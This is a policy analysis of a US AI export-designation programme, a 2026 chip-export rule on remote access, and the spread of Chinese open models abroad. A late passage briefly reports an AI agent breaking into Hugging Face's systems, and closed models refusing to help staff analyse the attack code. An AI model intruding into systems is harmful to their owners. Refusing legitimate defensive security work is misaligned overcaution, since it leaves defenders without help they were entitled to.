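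Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, leads a package with several companies. It probably didn't need them to qualify, since Amazon designs AI chips, trains models and sells its own data and security tools. Partners let it offer products that customers may prefer to Amazon's, but they also make the package harder to run. When one company's application stops working with another's model, someone has to work out which company is responsible. The anchor member answers to the Commerce Department for the consortium, but a buyer would be wise to specify in the contract who will fix such problems.

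Salesforce sells software that companies and governments use to manage their dealings with customers and citizens. Stan describes the main components of its package:

- **Hyperforce** is the cloud system on which the package runs, using American infrastructure.
- **Informatica**, a data-management business that Salesforce bought in 2025, handles data governance, which includes controlling who can use which records.
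- **xGen** is Salesforce's own family of models, which customers can use alongside models from other developers.
- **Agentforce** is the platform for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as answering a citizen's question and updating the file.

Stan lists no separate security product, so the package may rely on protections built into these systems. "American infrastructure" could mean either machines in the United States or machines elsewhere that American companies run. A government whose laws require health records to stay in the country would need to know which.

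Salesforce confirmed its place on the list on November 19. In its press release, which Targeted News Service carried the next day, the company used the government's new term, promising to bring "Trusted American SI" to world markets. It emphasized governed data, a choice of models, and agents for government services and business. Kendall Collins, who runs Missionforce, the company's government cloud business, leads the bid, so foreign governments are probably the main target.

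Salesforce says its technology already plays some part in the work of governments in over 30 countries and that every US Cabinet department uses it. This is a useful customer base, though the technology could be anything from a contact database to a system of AI agents. The figures cover business Salesforce had before the designation and don't show whether it has received new orders since.

### AMD's foreign partners

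AMD's partners include the Saudi AI company HUMAIN, the Canadian language model developer Cohere, and the Japanese telecommunications group NTT. The HUMAIN package builds on an existing relationship. In August, the American network equipment maker Cisco (2026) announced that systems with AMD's MI355X chips were running in Saudi Arabia and serving HUMAIN's customers there and abroad.

The three companies plan to add up to 250 megawatts of AI infrastructure from 2027, according to Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026). Their joint venture aims for a total of up to 1,000 megawatts by 2030. These figures measure the electricity the data centres can draw, which is how the industry usually describes their size. TensorWave's 457-megawatt deal with OpenAI is nearly twice as large as the planned Saudi addition.

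The joint venture is separate from the export package, and its first systems were working 11 weeks before Commerce published the list, so AMD and HUMAIN didn't need the designation to start doing business together. The designation could still help them with later chip shipments or with customers outside the joint venture. But if the package mostly leads to sales the partners had already planned, it will be the kind of deal Winter-Levy and Tawil warned about, one that industry would have pursued anyway.

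It is unclear whether HUMAIN, Cohere or NTT is a National Champion Enterprise. A foreign partner needs that title only if it supplies the main hardware or the models, so the answer depends on what each of the three provides:

- **HUMAIN** could need it if Commerce treats the company as the main provider of computing power, because it would own the machines and rent them out. If AMD counts as the provider, HUMAIN can be an ordinary member.
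- **Cohere** is the most likely to need it, because it develops models and is not American-owned. It could avoid the requirement by supplying an open-weight model that an American company deploys and supports, or by providing only an application.
- **NTT** would not need it for running a network or adapting software for Japanese customers, but might if it supplied the main model.

The title applies only in the foreign company's home country, so it would help to know where AMD offers each package. If AMD offers Cohere's models in Europe as well as Canada, for instance, the package must qualify in some other way.

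OpenAI leads its own package and is also a partner in AMD's. Commerce cautions that the AMD and OpenAI package does not mean OpenAI's models run on AMD hardware in every country. The TensorWave deal shows that OpenAI uses AMD chips, but a customer in a particular country might reach the models through a data centre with different chips, perhaps in another country. A government that wants both the model and its data on local machines would have to ask for that specifically.

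### Who the "more than two dozen" companies were

The Wall Street Journal's figure of "more than two dozen" is higher than the 19 lead companies on the list but far lower than the total involved, since Nvidia's package alone has more than 50. The Journal's sources were most likely counting the lead companies plus some of the more prominent American partners, at least six of whom would be needed to bring the total to 25.

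All five companies that the Journal named as champions are on Commerce's list. Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI lead packages, while Anthropic is a partner. This overlap makes it more likely that the reported champions and Commerce's designations were the same plan, and Anthropic's inclusion is the best evidence for that. On the morning of November 16, EconoTimes had written only that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic "may also be included".

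### Google, Meta and SpaceX

Google probably isn't one of the 19 leaders, although it was an obvious candidate. It designs its own AI chips, rents out computing power and develops the Gemini models, so it could probably cover all five layers alone. But the INDIA New England News article on lead companies with Indian American chief executives counted four major ones, and Google wasn't among them. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is Indian American, and the article is unlikely to have left out such a well-known company if it had been on the list.

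This evidence is indirect and concerns only the lead role. Google could still supply part of another company's package. Salesforce already lets its ordinary customers use Google's models in Agentforce, though it may offer a different selection of models in the export package.

It is less clear whether Meta and SpaceX's AI division, which develops the Grok models, are included. The Journal named neither, but it identified only five of the more than two dozen companies. Either could be a partner, as Anthropic is, without leading a package.

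It is not known why any of the three is missing from the lead companies. A company might not have applied, might prefer to wait for a particular deal and use the on-demand track, or might have an application among the 45 without a designation in November. Its absence is therefore poor evidence that the administration has anything against it.

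## What a designation gives a company

The International Trade Administration's April notice promised each designated package "one or more" of four benefits: introductions and advocacy with foreign governments, a place at the programme's events, priority in export licensing, and priority referral to federal lenders. Designation doesn't come with money or a contract, and officials must judge that each benefit would serve the American interest before granting it. Read literally, the notice would let the agency meet its promise by giving a company only a place at a trade event.

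Companies had some reason to expect more. Axios' *How Trump's planned AI exports program works* (2025), published shortly before the launch, reported that those accepted would get federal loans, government investment and faster licensing. In March 2026 the International Trade Administration still said they might get "prioritized access" to federal credit programmes. The April notice offers only priority "routing" for referrals, which may get an application to the right agency sooner but doesn't oblige that agency to approve it. The Department of Commerce still advertises "priority access to federal financing" on the programme's website, but its FAQs repeat the conditions in the notice, and those conditions are the better guide for a company planning a foreign bid.

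The notice also states that designation does not guarantee an export licence, finance or other federal support, advocacy in any particular form, or a sale. Commerce can also support a competing consortium, or an American company outside the programme. Some of this is ordinary legal caution, since Commerce can't commit another agency's money or choose a foreign government's supplier. But Commerce runs the advocacy itself and BIS is one of its agencies, so it could have promised more in those areas, such as a target date for licence decisions.

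### Advocacy when a government is choosing

Commercial Service officers in embassies and consulates know the local ministries, explain how a tender works and arrange meetings. The Advocacy Center, in Washington, helps American companies that are competing with foreign ones for a government contract. The company applies for help, describes the contract and its competitors, and signs a pledge not to pay bribes. If the Center agrees that the bid is in the national interest, it may ask the ambassador to write to the minister or raise the bid at a meeting. For a very large contract, a cabinet secretary might call the minister.

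US government advocacy can matter when the buyer will depend on the supplier for years. A ministry choosing an AI system may worry about whether the US will let it buy replacement chips, and an ambassador can answer that with more authority than a salesman. Advocacy should matter much less if the ministry scores bids strictly on price and quality.

Companies could get this kind of help before the export programme existed, and companies outside it still can. Designation may bring an introduction earlier, before the ministry has written its requirements, when a supplier has the best chance of influencing them. But when several American companies bid for the same contract, the government normally supports American bidders in general instead of choosing between them. With 33 packages on the list, designated companies could often bid against each other. Designation is therefore likely to help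 most where a single American consortium faces Huawei, and least where AMD and Nvidia packages compete.

### What priority changes at BIS

A company that needs a licence tells BIS what it wants to ship, where, to whom and for what use. BIS checks the application and usually sends it to the departments of War, State and Energy, which have 30 days to make a recommendation. If the departments disagree, the case goes to a committee and then, if necessary, to more senior officials. A 1995 executive order allows 90 days for the whole process, but time spent waiting for the applicant to answer questions doesn't count, so a difficult case can take much longer.

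Priority review should mean that BIS starts reviewing a licence application sooner. According to the programme's website, BIS will provide "prioritized processing", but it is unclear whether the other departments have also agreed to work faster. The legal test and the conditions BIS can attach to a licence stay the same. Priority also helps less as more companies get it. AMD and Nvidia are both in the programme, so if they can link most of their large chip sales to a package, much of the queue may have priority.

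The programme may also save time by letting BIS use a consortium's proposal to study its standard hardware in advance. Applicants had to identify which products and destinations might raise export-control problems, even if they did not yet know the customer. But BIS can't settle in advance whether a particular buyer might let a Chinese company use the chips, which is often the harder question.

Many sales need no chip licence. The requirement covers three groups of countries, which include China, Russia and much of the Gulf, along with the five that BIS added in November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). Kenya isn't among them, so a consortium selling to Kenyan hospitals would probably need no chip licence and gain nothing from priority at BIS.

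### Three sources of finance

The financing tools that the 2025 order mentioned belong to several agencies. Three are most likely to matter:

| Agency | What it can offer | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Export-Import Bank (EXIM) | Loans to foreign buyers, guarantees to banks that lend to them, insurance against non-payment | Supports American exports; needs a reasonable assurance of repayment; the buyer usually pays at least 15 per cent up front |
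| Development Finance Corporation (DFC) | Loans, guarantees, equity investments, political risk insurance | Mainly backs private investment in developing countries |
| Trade and Development Agency (USTDA) | Grants for feasibility studies, pilot projects and technical assistance | Helps prepare projects in developing and middle-income countries; does not pay for the full system |

Which agency can help depends largely on who will own the equipment. If a ministry buys servers from an American company, EXIM is the natural lender. If a private company builds a data centre in the country and rents out computing power, the project looks more like an investment, which suits the DFC. A USTDA grant could come before either, while the ministry is still working out what it needs.

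Borrowing through EXIM can save a foreign buyer a substantial amount. A ministry that buys $100 million of equipment, pays $15 million itself and borrows the rest through EXIM at two percentage points below a commercial bank's rate would save $1.7 million in interest in the first year, before any fees. However, a company does not need a designation to apply to EXIM. Designation may get the request to the right official faster, but each agency still applies its own law and lending standards.

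### One sale from inquiry to delivery

Suppose Indonesia's health ministry wants AI software to help doctors read chest X-rays in 200 public hospitals. The ministry wants to keep patient records in the country, on machines it owns.

The ministry starts by asking the American embassy in Jakarta what is available. A Commercial Service officer shows it the packages offered for Indonesia and introduces it to the companies. Without the programme, the officer could still have suggested suppliers, but the ministry might have had to find out for itself which chips, models and security tools worked together. The programme could save the ministry a few months if the packages are ready to install, but much less if they are mostly lists of partners.

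The ministry then has to work out how many chips it needs, whether the power supply is adequate and which hospitals have a good enough connection. USTDA might pay for a study of these questions. Designation could help the request reach the agency, but it won't make the study faster. The study may also show that the ministry needs only part of the package, because a local company can supply the data centre equipment.

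Two American consortia and Huawei then bid in the tender. Both American bidders are on Commerce's list, so the ambassador recommends American technology without naming either consortium. That may help them against Huawei, but it gives neither an advantage over the other. Indonesian procurement law still applies, and the ministry can choose Huawei if its offer is better.

If an American consortium wins and the ministry asks EXIM for a loan, a referral from Commerce might save some weeks of looking for the right programme and contact. EXIM still has to judge whether Indonesia will repay, and the consortium still has to document where its equipment comes from.

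The consortium can now also name the customer in its licence application. If the application would normally wait five weeks before anyone at BIS looked at it, and priority cuts this to one, the ministry gets its chips four weeks earlier, provided nothing else holds them up. But BIS might ask how the ministry will keep outsiders from using spare computing power, and if the ministry takes two months to answer, priority won't shorten that delay.

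The ministry could avoid needing the licence by renting machines in Indonesia from an American cloud company, since the new rule exempts chips going to companies with American headquarters. The project might then start sooner, but the ministry would give up the ownership it wanted, and the consortium would get no benefit from priority licensing.

Once BIS approves the shipment, delivery depends on the companies. Designation doesn't give the consortium an earlier place in a chip maker's order book, and Commerce doesn't install the software or train the doctors. Four weeks is a small part of a project that could easily take two years, but it might still decide the sale if Huawei has machines ready to ship.

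### Does advocacy win contracts?

Commerce's Advocacy Center had "secured" more than $383 billion in deals since Trump returned to office in January 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals* (2026), a press release of October 22. The total comes from 216 signed contracts and includes $322.6 billion of American content.

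The $383 billion total averages about $1.8 billion a contract, so very large orders, possibly including aircraft, probably account for much of it. The International Trade Administration's *Press Releases* page shows that Commerce publicised Boeing's deal with Turkish Airlines in September 2025, but it is unclear whether the total includes that deal. A software company can't infer much from aircraft sales about its own chances of selling to a health ministry.

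The larger problem is that the total includes contracts that American companies won with the government's help but would have won anyway. Suppose a company has a 60 per cent chance of winning a $1 billion contract on its own, and advocacy raises this to 70 per cent. If the company wins, the whole $1 billion can go into the total, although the advocacy added only $100 million in expected sales. Companies also tend to ask for help with bids they are serious about, so the total could be large even if advocacy made no difference.

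Commerce compares the $383 billion with $73.4 billion in the same period of the Biden administration, a fivefold increase. But that earlier period began in January 2021, when the pandemic had badly hurt airlines and other large buyers. In 2025, several governments also promised big purchases of American goods during tariff negotiations with Trump. Government pressure may well have won those sales, but it would have come from tariffs, which the Advocacy Center doesn't set.

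Other official totals are hard to reconcile with this one. In July, *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* reported that Commerce had counted $428 billion in "client-verified" deals in 2025, while the State Department said it had contributed to more than $515 billion in commercial gains since January 2025. Commerce's figure for one year is larger than the Advocacy Center's for 21 months, so it presumably covers more kinds of help. The three totals can't be added because the same contract could be in all of them.

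Research on export promotion offers a more modest but more credible case for designation. *Export Promotion Agencies* (Lederman, Olarreaga and Payton, 2010) found that national agencies in 103 countries increased exports on average, though returns diminished strongly as budgets grew. The benefits seemed to come partly from helping exporters overcome trade barriers and a lack of information. This is encouraging for a small American security company that is unknown in Jakarta, but less relevant to Microsoft.

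There is also good evidence that export finance matters. EXIM could not approve most large deals between 2015 and 2019, first because its legal authority lapsed and then because its board had too few members. Kabir, Matray, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *EXIM's Exit*, used this interruption to compare companies that had relied on the bank with others. The affected companies lost export revenue and cut investment and jobs, and the damage was greater among those that had trouble raising money elsewhere. Neither study is about AI or measures the value of being on a government list, but they suggest that the programme will do most for smaller companies and for buyers who can't easily borrow, if the referrals lead to loans.

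### Too few people to sell it

All of this depends on officials having time to do it. The July hearing raised doubts about whether Commerce and the State Department had enough staff for their growing commercial work, and whether their responsibilities were clear. At the many American posts without a Foreign Commercial Service office, State Department officers usually handle commercial work alongside their other duties, so a company designated by Commerce may depend on them for help.

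An officer who also promotes medical devices and farm machinery is unlikely to know 33 AI packages in detail, and will probably mention the two or three best-known companies. Staff shortages could therefore hurt smaller companies most. Those companies also have the greatest need for an introduction, because large companies have their own salespeople abroad and can get a meeting with a minister without help.

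### Early deals

On November 23, a week after the designations, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced an agreement with Qatar that might look like the programme's first big success. The department agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate.

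But Commerce did not mention the export programme when it announced the deal. It linked the agreement to the economic partnership that Trump and Qatar had announced in May 2025, before the programme existed, so there is no good reason to credit the sale to the list. Designated companies may well supply some of the chips, but the programme would deserve credit only if designation had brought them the customer, or a licence or loan they would otherwise have received later or not at all.

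Unlike designation, the agreement also commits Commerce to authorising chips up to a fixed number, subject to security requirements that include checks on who uses them. For a company selling to Qatar, that commitment is probably more useful than a faster review of its application.

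## The chip export rule issued alongside the list

On November 16, 2026, the day Commerce designated the packages, BIS filed a rule that makes some of the chips in them harder to ship. Since the rule took effect on November 19, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any overseas data centre that supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies. They also need one for most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule formally ends the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule.

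BIS issued the chip export rule as an "interim final" rule, which means it put all 132 pages into effect before asking for comments. Agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Companies have until January 19, 2027 to comment.

### Renting chips that Chinese companies cannot buy

American controls have kept Chinese companies from importing the most advanced AI chips since 2022, but those companies could still rent them abroad. BIS had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. A developer in Hangzhou could therefore log in to a data centre in Malaysia and train a model on Nvidia chips there.

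Megaspeed, a Singapore company, used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to set up data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026). Tan's *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, a related firm, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in the Malaysian state of Johor. On November 24 the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on its trade blacklist.

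The new rule controls exports of chips, although AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip research firm of that name, describes it as treating remote access as an export. Anyone who exports an advanced chip, or passes it on abroad, needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that supplies significant computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those countries, so Alibaba can't avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security text, the rule applies to data centres "wherever located", although Johnson wrote that it covers those in the embargoed countries. Chips for a site in Norway therefore need a licence if the site has a large enough Chinese customer.

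An operator that buys the chips first and finds a Chinese customer later also needs a licence for the change of use. Operators that already had such customers when the rule came out have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people, so a Chinese social media company can keep renting chips for its video feed. The exception could be hard to enforce, because the same chips can often train a language model and the operator may not be able to see what its customer is running.

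The rule also appears not to cover Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States, because those chips are never exported. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would let BIS regulate remote access itself. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* links the bill to a perceived gap in the agency's authority. That perceived gap probably helps explain why BIS tied the new control to shipments.

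### How much computing power is "significant"

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to both Morrison Foerster and Wiley. TPP measures how much arithmetic a chip can do at full speed:

**TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers used**

The length matters because a chip can work faster on shorter, less precise numbers. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many AI developers have used for training, can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. It can do roughly twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so the product is nearly the same either way. In its standard server version:

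- One H100 has a TPP of 989 × 16 = 15,824.
- The threshold is therefore 12,000,000 ÷ 15,824, or about 758 H100s.

Newer chips reach the threshold sooner. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 333 of them are enough.

This is a lot of computing power for a university department but not for a data centre. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 758 chips need roughly 1 megawatt before cooling. Malaysia's 117 data centres have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, an average of about 200 megawatts each, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa 2026). An operator could exceed the threshold by renting a very small part of its site to one Chinese AI developer.

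Operators must add up the chips a company rents across "linked" data centres, which share work and data over a network as a single system. If a Chinese company rents 500 H100s at one site and 300 at a linked site, the total of 800 puts the operator over the threshold. The company might instead rent 700 from each of several unconnected operators. This would work poorly for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly, but it could work well for answering separate questions from millions of users.

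### Five countries, and the end of the Diffusion Rule

Exporters need a licence for the five named countries even if the data centre has no Chinese customers. Commerce Secretary Lutnick determined that chips sold there have a higher-than-normal risk of being diverted to places the United States does not allow. He can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face penalties, including import restrictions.

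The exclusion for buyers with American headquarters also covers their foreign subsidiaries, as long as the exporter reports the shipment. It doesn't apply to the data centre control, so an American company still needs a licence if it plans to supply more than the threshold to a Chinese customer from a site abroad.

The Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, would have been much broader. It set up licensing for advanced chips worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also added a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. The American chip industry's trade association, SIA (2025), objected that the rule "risks undermining U.S. leadership". BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

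Its formal end therefore changes little in practice, though it gives companies more certainty. For example, an American developer that wants to install a private model on a foreign ministry's own machines no longer has to worry that officials might revive the control on weights. BIS still applies its older rule on chips made abroad with American technology worldwide, so a chip from a Taiwanese factory can still need an American licence.

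### Two sales in Malaysia

Suppose a Malaysian company and an American cloud company each build a data centre in Johor. Each orders 2,000 H100s, and neither plans to serve Chinese customers. The Malaysian company's supplier has to get a licence before shipping, while the American company's supplier only has to report the shipment.

| Planned use of the chips | Malaysian operator | American operator |
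|---|---|---|
| No Chinese customers | Licence | No licence, but the exporter reports the shipment |
| More than 12 million TPP for a Chinese company | Licence | Licence |

The Malaysian company now has a reason to buy through a designated package, since its application would get priority at BIS. If priority saves four weeks, as in the Indonesian example, and the company can rent out each of its 2,000 chips around the clock for $2 an hour, getting them earlier is worth about $2.7 million in revenue. The American company gains nothing from priority because it has no licence to wait for.

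So the rule makes designation more valuable only because it creates a delay that designation can shorten. In October the Malaysian company could have bought the same chips without designation or the delay. Even with priority, it is worse off than its American competitor, which can promise customers an opening date because it doesn't have to wait for BIS. Banks are also likely to prefer a project that doesn't depend on a licence.

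The Malaysian company could instead lease its building to the American one, which would own the chips and probably qualify for the exclusion. Malaysia would still get the construction work and some of the tax revenue, but an American company would control the computing power. Local ownership is still possible in these five countries, but American ownership is now easier, which conflicts with the spirit of Kratsios's promise in Delhi that countries could own their AI data centres.

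The difference has a reasonable security justification. American authorities can inspect and punish a company based in the United States much more easily than one in Johor, and the Megaspeed case gives them reason to worry about intermediaries in the region. But a Malaysian operator with only local customers bears the same licensing burden as one that hopes to serve Alibaba.

Data centres and cloud computing made up RM123.5 billion, or 35.2 per cent, of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mustaffa. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, told him that capital had "become more selective" and that projects dependent on Chinese customers could struggle to get funding. An unnamed former manager of a Malaysian data centre project thought that up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia might never be built.

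By early December, SemiAnalysis had tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers had delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Nvidia had also reportedly told partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. The $12.58 billion is an early figure, and it includes delays, which are much less serious than cancellations. Some of the orders may go ahead once companies have licences or understand the rule better.

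Malaysia's government has mostly cooperated. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said operators should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He also asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and what data centres may provide to third parties, The Star reported in *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026).

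### Can Washington promote and restrict at the same time?

The administration says that promoting American technology abroad and restricting its use are compatible, and that both serve American leadership in AI. When the Bureau of Industry and Security released the rule, it said the United States was committed to promoting its technology abroad "for legitimate commercial purposes" while keeping others from using it against American security. The rule gives weapons development and cyber-espionage as examples of what rented computing power could support.

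This argument also has a commercial side. If a Chinese developer trains its next model on American chips in Johor, that model may then compete with the American packages in Jakarta or Nairobi. A chip sold to an Indonesian hospital, by contrast, makes another country more reliant on American technology. The government can therefore want more sales to buyers like the hospital and fewer that supply Chinese developers without contradicting itself.

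It is less clear that the two policies came from a single plan. Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and the BIS release took the unusual step of saying so. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told the Wall Street Journal that this showed Commerce had "resisted publishing this rule to the bitter end", TechSpot reports. McGuire inferred this from the release, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also said that Commerce stood in the way of action on chip exports. Commerce, which is in charge of selling American AI, may have seen the rule as an obstacle.

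Policy towards China has also moved in both directions. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming that it would deny licences to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, provided the exporter meets certain conditions. The H200 has the same processing performance as the H100, with more memory. A Chinese company can therefore apply to buy the sort of chips it now needs permission to rent in large numbers. BIS can defend this as consistent because it reviews both case by case. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that H200 sales help China to develop better frontier models, which the November rule is meant to prevent.

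The main objection to new licensing is that it drives buyers to Chinese suppliers. Jensen Huang made a similar argument before he resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, when he lobbied Trump to keep controls loose so that American companies competing abroad could help push back Chinese rivals. He had an obvious commercial interest, but the mechanism is plausible, because a buyer that can't tell when its chips will arrive, or whether Washington will change the terms again, has more reason to consider buying from Huawei.

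The objection is strongest for buyers with no connection to China, such as the Indonesian health ministry, which pose little risk but have to wait for a licence if they want to own the machines. The objection is much weaker for the data centre control, since a Chinese developer that loses access to Nvidia chips in Johor was never going to stay loyal to the American stack. The same rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, which could limit how many chips they have to sell abroad.

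The $12.58 billion doesn't settle the question, because a delayed order for American chips is not a sale for Huawei. Contracts for Chinese hardware signed by operators in the five countries would be better evidence. Such contracts are at least possible in Malaysia. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said on December 1 that the country would not stop Chinese companies from investing there and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). That headline refers to a different rule, under which American companies would export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States.

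### Qatar's negotiated access

Qatar secured its access through the November agreement between governments, which covers up to 300,000 chips. If these are only as powerful as H100s, the total is nearly 400 times the threshold for a data centre with Chinese customers.

The deal's security requirements cover physical and remote access to the chips, as well as checks on customers. The U.S. Department of Commerce says BIS will monitor compliance continuously. Like the November rule, the requirements address the risk that a Chinese company could use the chips remotely. But Qatar, unlike a Malaysian operator, knows how many chips it can plan for.

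Qatar also had more to offer, through an economic partnership with Washington that is supposed to be worth at least $1.2 trillion, including investment in the United States. Few countries could match that, so negotiated access may mostly help rich ones. American operators again did well, since they will run the data centres that receive up to two-thirds of the chips, but QAI's share still gives Qatar substantial locally owned computing power.

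Malaysia, Indonesia and the other three countries could seek similar terms, perhaps offering inspections and customer checks in exchange for a guaranteed number of chips. Malaysia has already told its data centres not to host or serve the seven blacklisted companies. A guarantee would weaken the objection about Chinese suppliers, because local buyers would know how many American chips to expect. It would also make priority review less important to them.

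## Chinese open models abroad and the American offer

The export programme is supposed to win foreign buyers away from Chinese technology, but much of that technology now spreads without being sold. A developer in Nairobi or Jakarta can download a good Chinese model in an afternoon, with no tender or contract. American officials never hear about the choice, so they can't argue for an alternative.

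### How far the models have spread

Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, a New York company that runs the main website for publishing and downloading open models. Hugging Face (2026) reported in March that Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of its downloads over the previous year, more than any other country's. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked only about 1,500 of the better-known language models and found a larger lead. Between late 2023 and March 2026, users downloaded the Chinese models 1.15 billion times, about 56 per cent of the total, and the American models 723 million times. The American models had been ahead until the summer of 2025.

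Downloads are a poor guide to use. Hugging Face counts a download whenever a computer requests a model's files, so a test program that fetches the same model every night adds 365 a year, while a bank that downloads a model once and runs it for 10,000 employees adds one. Tiny models, with fewer than a billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), also account for 83 per cent of all-time downloads, and those with more than 100 billion for only 1 per cent, according to 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's summer report.

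Download counts for the same models can also differ widely. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Alibaba's Qwen, the most popular Chinese family, had more than 3 billion downloads in six months. Lambert and Brand had counted 942 million over more than two years. Fortune's figure presumably covers more kinds of model, since Lambert and Brand left out image generators and several other types. Qwen is well ahead on either count. Fortune gives Google 418 million downloads and Meta 227 million for 2026.

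Adaptations are better evidence of lasting interest, because someone has to work on the model to make one. Chinese models were the basis for 70 per cent of new adaptations in February 2026, up from 10 per cent in November 2023, according to Lambert and Brand. By the summer, Qwen had 151,448 derivatives and Google's models had 82,506, according to Hugging Face figures quoted by Constellation Research. Many of these derivatives have hardly any users, though, and a hospital that adapts a model for its own staff will probably never publish the result.

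OpenRouter, an American service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one account, measures use more directly by counting tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. It processed 210 trillion tokens in the week to November 22. Six of the nine most used models were Chinese, and they handled 111 trillion tokens, or 53 per cent, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The full Chinese share must be higher, because this figure excludes Chinese models ranked below ninth.

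American companies do better when measured by spending. Programming is the largest category of spending on OpenRouter, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took 22 per cent of it, according to *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026). The leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, took 10.1 per cent. OpenRouter's figures probably overstate the Chinese share of the whole market, because the platform attracts developers who compare prices, whereas large companies are more likely to buy directly from OpenAI or through Microsoft.

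These worldwide figures do not separate users in China from users abroad. Hugging Face has been hard to reach from mainland China since 2023, which suggests most of its downloads come from elsewhere, but some Chinese developers use copies of the site.

Rockbridge Network Korea, a South Korean think tank, examined 1,845 models that Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026. It found that 49.3 per cent were based on Chinese models, up from 1.2 per cent in 2023, while 35.9 per cent were based on American models and 14.9 per cent on Korean ones. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026) relayed the study in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper that had an obvious interest in the result but was citing the Korean press. South Korea is a close American ally with capable model developers of its own, so it isn't an easy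 market for China.

There is less evidence about governments. AI Singapore, a state-backed research programme, released a version of its Southeast Asian language model based on Qwen in November 2025, after basing earlier versions on models from Meta and Google. Most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that American companies published in the first seven months of 2026 were also adaptations or conversions of Chinese ones, according to Tencent Technology (腾讯科技).

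### Why buyers choose them

Cost is often a company's first concern. UBS research described in 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* found that about 60 per cent of businesses had put some limit on their AI spending by June. One common way to save is "model routing", which means sending simple tasks to a cheap model and hard problems to an expensive one. A trade ministry, for example, might use DeepSeek to sort its mail and Claude to check a treaty. Many users of Chinese models are therefore still paying customers of American companies.

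*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, argues that low prices and open release also reinforce each other. More users produce more adaptations and improvements, which attract further users.

A buyer that runs an open model on its own machines keeps its data there and can fine-tune the model on local languages or legal terms without asking the developer. Once the buyer has the weights, neither the developer nor a foreign government can take them back.

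Buyers without their own machines also get some of this security, because any hosting company can offer an open model. In October, *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a comparison on ModelIndex.ai, listed 26 providers for an earlier Kimi model. A customer that has a dispute with one provider can switch to another and keep the same model.

Hugging Face had its own reason to value control over the models it uses this year, after an AI agent broke into its systems. Staff tried to analyse the attack code with leading closed models, which refused because of their safety rules. They completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, on the company's own computers, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). The refusals are defensible, since a developer with millions of customers can't easily tell a defender from an attacker. But a government's cybersecurity agency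 could have the same problem, and it might not want an American company's rules to limit what it can investigate.

### Kimi, Ergo and the closed American models

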